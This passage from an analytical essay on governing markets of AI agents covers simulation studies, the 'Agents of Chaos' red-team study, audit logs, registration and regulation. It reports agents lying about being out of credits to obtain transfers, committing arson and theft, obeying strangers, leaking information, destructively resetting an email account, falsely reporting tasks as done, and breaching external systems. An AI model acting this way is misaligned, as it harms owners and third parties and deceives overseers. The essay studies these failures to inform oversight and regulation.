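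In a separate world without puzzles, the agents made no transfers. Zhang and Shang conclude that the ability to send resources is not enough to start exchange when there is no work to do. That may be true, but a single world is weak evidence, since two worlds with work also had no transfers. The agents without work died because they reached a limit on model calls, not because they ran out of energy, so they had little reason to ask each other for more energy.

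The study's best test measured the effects of giving an elected agent power. In six of the main worlds, the agents elected one of their number to decide who could attempt each puzzle. In the other six, they held the same elections, but the winner had no power and the system assigned puzzles at random. Inequality in energy and access to work was higher where the winner had real power, though this effect only just met the standard of significance that the researchers had set in advance. Agents in those worlds also traded votes for access to puzzles three times, which never happened in the others. Elected allocators with real power also brought benefits, as fewer days passed with puzzles unassigned and the longest periods without work were shorter.

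When Zhang and Shang removed the consequences of running out of energy, transfers fell from 41 in comparable worlds to one. Agents still competed for puzzles and made 36 promises of access to them. Removing the instruction to survive made little difference to how often agents helped others stay alive. An auditor trying to predict such behaviour would learn more from what agents can gain or lose than from the wording of their instructions.

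### Five towns, fifteen days

Emergence World is a larger simulation by the company Emergence AI. Ten agents live in a town with more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall where they vote on new rules. They have to keep up their energy or they die. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, ran five versions of the town for 15 days with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. In each of four towns, all ten agents used the same model, while the fifth town had a mixture of models. The figures for survivors come from the paper, and those for crimes come from Emergence AI's own post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

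| Model | Alive at the end | Crimes | Course of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | Agents voted on 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Crimes were still rising at the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | All agents died within about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | All agents died within seven days |
| All four mixed | 3 | 352 | Crimes levelled off when seven agents had died |

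The company has published figures for only one "representative" run of each town. It says it ran each version several times with broadly consistent outcomes, but it doesn't say how many times. Readers therefore can't tell how often a Grok town collapses or a mixed town loses seven agents. The published violation counts for the mixed town also differ. The paper gives 237 rather than 352 and doesn't explain the difference.

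The violence was less spontaneous than the summary suggests. Agents had to maintain their "influence", and their instructions listed punching and intimidating others as ways to do this, though they also stated that physical violence was criminal. The agent assigned to mediate conflicts was told to manufacture them, including through physical confrontations. But all five towns had the same instructions and the Claude agents committed no crimes, so the choice of model clearly mattered. The models were mostly the cheaper versions of each company's models, and all are now well behind the best.

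### What happened in mixed company

Emergence AI claims that Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves, "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town. It concludes that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

The detailed record supports a narrower claim, because only one of the two Claude agents in the mixed town committed any violations. That agent, Kade, threatened a Gemini agent called Flora once and stole from it twice, all on day 10. By then Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the town library twice. Kade committed no other violations in 4,122 actions. The paper's definition of a crime covers punches, thefts and arson, so the threat should not count as one.

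In the Claude-only town, the agent with Kade's role took 1,826 actions without a violation. At its average violation rate from the mixed town, there was still about a one-in-four chance of seeing none. The difference in circumstances is stronger evidence than this calculation. Nobody in the Claude-only town had burned down anyone's home, so Kade may have been just as ready to retaliate there but never had a reason. Its violations in the mixed town would then reflect a fixed tendency that the Claude-only test failed to provoke, rather than a norm learned from others. Kade also never took up arson, the crime it had suffered most.

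Other agents broke rules less often in the mixed town than in towns where every agent ran on the same model. Violations fell from 4.6 to 0.4 per cent of actions for Grok agents and from 5.3 to 4.2 per cent for Gemini agents. If every model had broken rules as often as it did in its own town, the mixed town would have had roughly 385 violations instead of 237.

### Do safe agents make a safe system?

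If they did, a regulator could test each model alone and approve any market of models that had passed. Emergence World gives some support to this idea. In the town with the best-behaved agents, no agent died or committed a crime, and in the mixed town two Gemini agents committed 91 per cent of the violations. Keeping badly behaved agents out of a market would probably prevent much harm.

The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes, but they all died because they failed to do what they needed to survive. Nearly all of them would have passed a test for forbidden acts. The Claude town also had a problem that didn't show up in the crime figures. Akkil and colleagues checked suspected lies against the record of payments and found 18 messages in which an agent falsely claimed to have no credits left, often to get others to send some. This was the most in any town, though agents often sent the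 same lie to several others, so there were far fewer separate episodes.

More generally, the claim fails because a test of a single agent holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, while in a market the others respond. Either of the two booksellers' pricing programs would have been harmless against a rival with a fixed price. Kade's retaliation was likewise a response to another agent's arson, so a test without an arsonist could not have revealed it.

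A model can pass a test of a few thousand actions and still cause frequent trouble when many people use it. The two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three violations in 8,168 actions. At that rate, a market with a million actions a day would have about 370 violations daily.

Akkil and colleagues recommend limits that the surrounding software enforces. In their town, the ban on arson was only a written rule that agents could ignore, but the software did not let agents vote outside the town hall. AP2's spending limits are meant to work in a similar way. Such limits work only for actions that the designers foresaw and a computer can recognise. They would not have stopped the false claims of poverty, which agents made in ordinary messages.

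Attempts to isolate agents can also fail. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Greenblatt (2026), who reported on the same investigation, writes that about 700 agents joined the attack, although they ran in separate, supposedly isolated environments.

### Two weeks of trying to break six agents

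The agents in Emergence World never had to deal with human strangers. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues invited twenty AI researchers to attack six OpenClaw agents over two weeks in February 2026. Four agents ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. All six had email accounts, lasting memory and wide control over their own virtual computers, and they shared chat servers with their owners, other agents and the visiting researchers.

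In one case, a researcher asked another person's agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After more pressure, it proposed resetting its whole email account as a "nuclear" option, asked the researcher to confirm, and went ahead. It did not need its owner's permission at any point. It lost access to its mail and did not properly check that the secret was gone.

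The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who did not own them, gave away sensitive information and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. Some falsely reported that they had finished a task. If an agent with a payment account obeyed a stranger, the stranger could spend its owner's money.

The study shows that such failures are possible but, as the paper states, does not measure how common they are. The agents also had more freedom than OpenClaw's developers advise. OpenClaw's security guidance warns against letting untrusted people message an agent directly, but an agent that bargains with strangers would have to accept such messages.

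People started most of the actions of the laboratory's agents. The agents could set themselves tasks and work through them on a timer, but they rarely did, and they usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own. Moltbook's agents ran on the same software, which makes it less likely that they founded religions unprompted. However, Moltbook's instruction file gave its agents a standing reason to post, which the laboratory's agents lacked.

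Shapira and colleagues could reconstruct the loss of the email account because they had logs of every conversation. An owner without those logs would have found only that the mail was gone and that their agent had removed it. Even with the logs, it is debatable who should answer for the damage: the stranger who asked, the owner who gave the agent so much control, or the company whose model complied.

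## What legislatures, courts and regulators can see and stop

Shapira and colleagues could read every log because they ran all six agents. Public bodies rarely have such access, because the agents in a market belong to many firms and people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the research organisation Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, examines what a firm can no longer see or control once its agents deal with other people's. It makes no policy recommendations, but it sets out who could act on each risk and where nobody can.

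### Three settings

The institute distinguishes three settings by how much governance any two agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can inspect or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules and use common infrastructure, as sellers do in an online marketplace. The government's summary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators but is routine because both follow a shared framework. In an open environment, agents interact with unfamiliar agents through public infrastructure, and no central authority sets the rules.

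Four tasks become harder from one setting to the next.

| Task | One organisation | Several under shared rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution: who caused this, and for whom? | One firm can keep all the records | Each firm holds part of the record | Many agents have no verifiable identity |
| Authorisation: did the agent have permission? | The firm can withdraw permission if its agents keep checking | A deal may bind the firm before it can step in | Copies of an agent may keep running after its owner shuts it down |
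| Oversight: can people follow events and intervene? | Agents act faster than people can review | No firm sees inside the others' agents | No operator sits between the agents to watch them all |
| Evaluation: does the whole system work safely? | The firm can test all its agents together | Firms must test jointly or guess how other agents behave | Strangers can hide abilities, and tests go out of date |

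Complete records do not always settle who is at fault. In mid-2025 several models were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment where agents share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet then created an empty file whose name implied that it held the list, and four agents spent four days looking for the contacts while people repeatedly told them that no list existed. Anyone can see from the logs which agent did what, but it is still debatable whether the main fault was the invention, the empty file or the refusal to believe the correction.

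The institute writes that a firm enters a riskier setting by choice. It also warns that a system built for human customers changes setting as soon as a customer sends an agent instead. The warning seems more accurate, since a firm may already be dealing with strangers' agents without having chosen to. It cannot reliably tell, because an undeclared agent can use the website meant for people.

The evidence is thinnest for open environments. When the institute consulted firms in mid-2026, most limited their outward-facing agents to narrow tasks, and few deliberately connected agents to one another. Some of the failures the institute describes, such as agents taking over the registries they depend on, have not happened on any scale. But agents are already building much of what other agents use. Among public servers that offer tools to agents, the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6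 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later.

### A purchase under an old limit

In one of the institute's examples, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. The agent bargains with a seller's agent for several days. Meanwhile the company realises that it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit in its permissions system. The purchasing agent checked its limit only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000.

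Suppose the price was $18,000. The permissions system accurately records a limit of $10,000 for that day, the agent's log accurately records the $20,000 limit it found when it checked, and the seller's log accurately records an accepted offer. If courts treated software like a human agent, the company would probably have to pay, because, as Hadfield and Koh explain, a principal is usually liable for acts within an agent's actual or apparent authority. The correction ended the agent's actual authority to spend $18,000, but the seller could not have known that.

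A second check just before the purchase would have prevented the mistake. The institute also suggests a cooling-off period before deals become final. That would protect buyers from more kinds of error, but sellers would have to hold stock for buyers who were still free to look for a better price.

The problem is harder when the agent carries its authority as a signed credential, because in an open environment the owner cannot reliably tell everyone who might check the credential that it is no longer valid. A signed payment mandate has the same weakness. Current systems deal with this by making credentials expire quickly. If each credential lasts an hour, an outdated limit can remain in force for at most an hour, but an agent that runs for 30 days needs 720 credentials.

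### Why separate logs do not join up

A court settling the dispute would want both companies' logs merged into one sequence. The companies may use different names for the same agent and different numbers for the same deal, and their clocks may not match. They also have reason to distrust each other's records. A buyer that regretted an expensive purchase could backdate a log entry to make it look as if it had cut the spending limit before the deal.

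The institute's remedy has three parts: an identity system that every participant can check, a signature by each firm on the records of its own agents, and a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A common way to build such a log is to give each record a code that depends on the record before it:

code(n) = H(code(n − 1), record n).

H is a hash function, like the one that ties AP2's mandates to an order. Suppose the buyer sends its latest code to the marketplace every hour. If the buyer later inserts a false entry, every code after that entry changes, and the codes no longer match those the marketplace holds. The marketplace doesn't need to see the records, so this check reveals almost nothing about the buyer's business.

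The method reveals later changes to a record, but not entries that were false when the firm made them or events it never recorded. A signature proves only that the firm stood by its version. Two parties' logs can also match even when they understand an order differently. In another of the institute's examples, two agents exchange an order for coffee with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The buyer expects 18 bags on 7 March, while the supplier plans to send 18 crates on 3 July.

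The Consolidated Audit Trail joins the records of many brokers and exchanges, but only because the SEC ordered them to report in a common format. Nobody has issued such an order for agents that shop or bargain.

### Why no participant sees the pattern

Some patterns appear only across thousands of deals, so joining the records of one deal does not reveal them. Suppose three insurers sell nearly identical policies and shopping agents act for 300,000 customers. One insurer cuts its price by $5, and most of the agents switch to it. The insurer now has more customers than it can handle and raises its price, so the agents move to the next cheapest, which soon does the same. Each agent's log shows a series of sensible savings, and each insurer sees only its own customers arriving and leaving. Only someone with figures from all three could see that the same customers were moving repeatedly between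 them.

Where one company runs the marketplace, it can look for such patterns. The institute suggests that it watch for synchronised price changes and suspend the agents involved. However, a marketplace that takes a percentage of every sale may earn more when prices are high, so it would be unwise to rely on it alone to detect collusion. In an open environment, no company can see enough of the trading to find these patterns. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted trading to prevent wider harm.

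### Do powers over a model reach a market?

The EU has some of the strongest powers over AI developers. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026), the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the EU market since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

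The Commission could evaluate some interactions by putting several copies of a model into a simulated market, as Fish and colleagues did with GPT-4, and checking whether prices stay high. The EU's code of practice for providers of the most capable models also lists collusion and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies providers should consider. But the outcome in a real market also depends on sellers' instructions and competitors' models, which no single provider controls. If ten shops use models from four providers and their prices stay high, every model may have passed its evaluation and every provider may have obeyed the law, in which case the Commission could not fine anyone under these powers.

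Competition law reaches further, because the Commission can open an inquiry into a whole sector and require firms to supply information even if it suspects none of them of an offence. Its 2015–2017 inquiry into online selling collected evidence from nearly 1,900 companies and found that many retailers used software to track competitors' prices. An authority could use the same power to request prompts, model versions and price histories from every large seller in a market, then use these records to run regret-based audits. However, such an inquiry can take two years, and firms cannot supply prompts they did not keep.

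Courts can compel a firm to hand over records, but they need a case and a defendant. Some harms result from many reasonable acts, none of them decisive. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much as the law treats a company. This might suit agents that share a plan or pool their earnings. The two booksellers' programs did neither. A court would have found no group to hold responsible and no common fund to pay damages.

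### What financial regulators require

Financial regulators demand much more of firms that trade automatically. A rule that the SEC adopted six months after the flash crash requires US brokers that give customers access to an exchange to check orders against credit limits before they reach the market. EU rules in force since 2018 require a firm that uses trading algorithms to notify its regulator, test the algorithms and be able to cancel all its unfilled orders at once. High-frequency traders must keep a time-stamped record of every order, including those they cancel. A firm that reports a completed trade must identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision.

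Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has also required financial firms to report major technology incidents, generally within a day of becoming aware of them, and to keep a register of their technology suppliers. The register could help to reveal when firms depend on the same model. Each firm chooses its own codes for its algorithms, so two funds that use the same language model would report different codes. But a regulator could compare their registers and find that they have the same supplier, though perhaps not that they use the same version or similar prompts.

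These rules work largely because financial firms need permission to operate, which a regulator can withdraw. A shop or a hobbyist whose agent trades online usually needs no such permission.

### A breach that the government heard about months later

Authorities can use any of these powers only if they know that something has happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that nobody told the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

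The delay was at least two months, in a case involving a well-known company and a public system. The government could not use its powers, however strong, on an incident it had not heard of. Data breach laws usually require whoever holds the data to report a breach, which helps little if the holder has not noticed the intruder.

A legislature could place the reporting duty on the agent's operator as well, with a short deadline and a penalty for missing it. To avoid overwhelming regulators with trivial reports, the law could limit the duty to unauthorised access and losses above a set amount. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that existing incident databases record harms only once they are public, and that firms worried about their reputation share little of what they find internally. A reporting duty would help with failures that firms find internally, but not with high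 prices or synchronised selling, where each operator may see nothing wrong with its own agent.

### Registration and identity

In the United States, companies have to register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts. Hadfield and Koh argue that agents need similar rules. Under one design, the owner of any agent that makes contracts would have to register it, and a named person or company would be liable for everything it did. An investigator could then trace an agent to its principal.

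Hadfield and Koh themselves raise the serious objection that few legal systems hold people liable for what they could not foresee or avoid, and someone who tells an agent to make $1 million cannot foresee every step it will take. One reply is that the owner chose to use the agent and can insure against its mistakes, while a stranger it harms may have had no such opportunity. This is a good reason to make the owner pay the victim first, but a weaker reason to leave the owner with the whole loss when the developer was at fault. The owner would therefore need a right to recover money from the developer.

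Another design would make the agent a legal person with assets that a court could seize. But if an agent with $500 caused a $50,000 loss, the victim would recover 1 per cent, and the owner could keep any money already received from the agent. Legal personhood would therefore protect owners more than victims unless the law also required a large deposit or insurance.

Both designs are hard to extend to every agent. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but nobody does so for agents that people run on their own computers. The Gradient Institute says agents lack a widely trusted equivalent of Let's Encrypt, a free automated service that issues the certificates browsers use to check websites. Tomašev and colleagues mention that a law could even ban transactions with unregistered agents. Honest businesses would then help enforce registration, but they would still struggle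 to recognise an agent that posed as a human customer.

### Proving a claim without revealing everything

A register of agents could end up recording what their owners buy. Verifiable credentials partly address this problem. An issuer such as a marketplace signs a statement, for example that a seller has completed 500 sales. The seller's agent stores the statement, and a buyer's agent checks the signature before dealing with the seller, though the buyer still has to trust the issuer.

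Tomašev and colleagues propose combining credentials with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. A buyer's agent could prove that it had enough money for a purchase without disclosing its budget, as the bicycle buyer's agent did in Project Deal. Agents could also create a fresh proof for each transaction, so observers could not easily link one person's purchases.

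Investigators would have the same trouble linking them. An independent body could reveal an identity when a court orders it, but that body would then hold the key to everyone's transactions and would attract thieves. Dividing the key among several institutions, so that none could use it alone, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

It is also unclear how long an agent's record should last. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever. A long record deters cheating, but it can concentrate trade on the few agents with long good histories. Deleting old entries would give newcomers and reformed agents a better chance, but it would weaken the deterrent.

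### Insulated markets

A government could try to keep agent markets apart from the rest of the economy instead of tracing harm after it has spread. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes markets separated from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside information only through approved gateways, and a person would check payments, messages and code before they had any effect outside the market.

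The paper proposes four layers of defence: market design (which would include insulation), basic safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. It argues that the layers would be robust if their failures were largely uncorrelated. For example, if each layer missed one dangerous action in ten, only one in 10,000 would get past all four if the failures were independent, but one in ten would get through if all the layers missed the same actions.

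Cost is the strongest objection to having people check everything. Ling and colleagues studied x402 payments that numbered about 488,000 a day and averaged about 32 cents each. Spending one minute on each payment would occupy more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days. In their earlier paper, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that automated overseers examine every transaction, a second automated system freeze suspicious ones, and people review only the hardest cases. If one payment in 1,000 reached a person and each review took ten minutes, about ten people could do the work.

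Most of the safety would then depend on the automated overseers, which may share the weaknesses of the agents they watch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites Kim and colleagues, who studied more than 350 language models and found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Human reviewers can also fail, because they stop looking closely after many routine approvals. The institute recommends planting known errors among the cases and measuring how many the reviewers catch. A regulator could require operators to report that figure, which would be more informative than the number of reviewers they employ.

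### Who may look at the records?

Firms have good reason to resist sharing their agents' logs. A pricing agent's prompt may contain the seller's whole strategy, and a competitor that obtained it could use it to undercut the seller or coordinate prices. Hadfield and Koh, who discuss the secrecy of AI developers, note that regulators in other fields routinely see confidential information. Inspectors enter drug factories, and tax authorities can demand financial records.

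In those fields, lawmakers had decided what firms must do before they decided what officials could inspect. With AI, governments need the information to decide whether and how to regulate. A sector inquiry partly meets this need because it lets an authority gather evidence before it has a new rule to enforce. Hadfield and Koh also warn that AI firms might manipulate what they share, as financial firms tend to game stress tests. Requiring firms to deposit hashes of their logs as they create them would make later manipulation easier to detect.

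The surveillance objection is stronger for ordinary shopping than for share trading, because a central record of agents' purchases would include people's medicines, books and travel. But regulators can often monitor collective patterns without names. To spot the customers circling among three insurers, a regulator needs only six totals an hour, one for the number of customers switching from each insurer to each of the others. If those totals looked wrong, it could ask a court for more detailed records. It cannot tell from totals whether 10,000 customers are real people or one operator's Sybil identities, so some investigations would still need a way to check identity.

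Central storage also adds to the cost, particularly if an investigator needs the text each agent read. It would be cheaper for firms to keep their own logs for a fixed period and deposit only the hashes, though they would still have to pay for storage.

A regulator with access to the records may still lack people who can interpret them. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of private regulators, which could probably hire specialists more easily. If they depended on the industry for their income, they would have a motive to be lenient, so a public authority would still need enough expertise to check their work. More staff will not be enough if agents stop communicating in language people can read. The Gradient Institute notes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5 discusses the model's tendency to produce illegible reasoning after training for performance.

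An authority that sees a dangerous pattern needs the right to interrupt it. A legislature could name the body that may order a pause across several platforms, limit how long the pause lasts, and protect operators that comply from lawsuits. Without such a law, each operator would have to decide for itself whether to stop trading, and would risk claims from its customers if it did.

### The case for decentralised governance

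National laws are poorly suited to a market where an agent, its owner and its trading partner may be in three different countries. A central registry would be a tempting target for attackers and easy for a government to abuse. The Gradient Institute therefore examines what it calls polycentric governance, in which agents' owners voluntarily adopt standards and services from several independent bodies. An agent would look for others that follow the same standards and treat the rest as untrustworthy.

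Ruan (2026) proposes a much more elaborate system in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*. Ruan objects that in existing designs an agent can plan a task, carry it out and judge the result itself. The proposed system would divide these powers among three branches, with programs on a blockchain enforcing the separation. One branch would set the task's rules and limits, another would carry out the task on protected hardware, and a third would check the result before any irreversible step. An independent check against the current $10,000 limit would have stopped the server purchase. Disputes would go to a "Judicial DAO", an online organisation that runs on blockchain rules. Participants would put up deposits in a digital token and lose them if they broke the rules.

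The best argument for this approach is that it makes safety a condition of taking part. If precautions are optional, a careful agent is slower and more expensive than a careless one and may lose business to it. Ruan cites a simulated economy, La Serenissima, in which 31.4 per cent of agents became deceptive during crises and accumulated wealth 234 per cent faster than honest ones.

The evidence that Ruan's system would work is much weaker. Ruan belongs to the foundation behind the framework, which uses its own token, and the main demonstration is a design for settling cross-border payments, not a functioning market. Ruan proposes progressive taxes to prevent monopolies, but an owner could avoid them by splitting its wealth among many identities unless the system could link them. Ethereum's experience is also discouraging, because a few firms build most of its blocks even though anyone may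 build them.

Legitimacy is also a problem, and Ruan accepts that it needs more theoretical work. Agents on a blockchain can harm people who never agreed to its rules. The system can confiscate a deposit, but it cannot make a company hand over its emails or compensate a victim whose loss exceeds the deposit. A voluntary standard has a similar limit, because the most dangerous operators can refuse to adopt it.

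Decentralised systems are more promising as a source of evidence than as a replacement for public authority. Identity standards and tamper-evident logs can work across borders without any single government owning them. A court could accept such a log as proof of what two agents agreed and still decide whether the agreement was lawful and who should pay.
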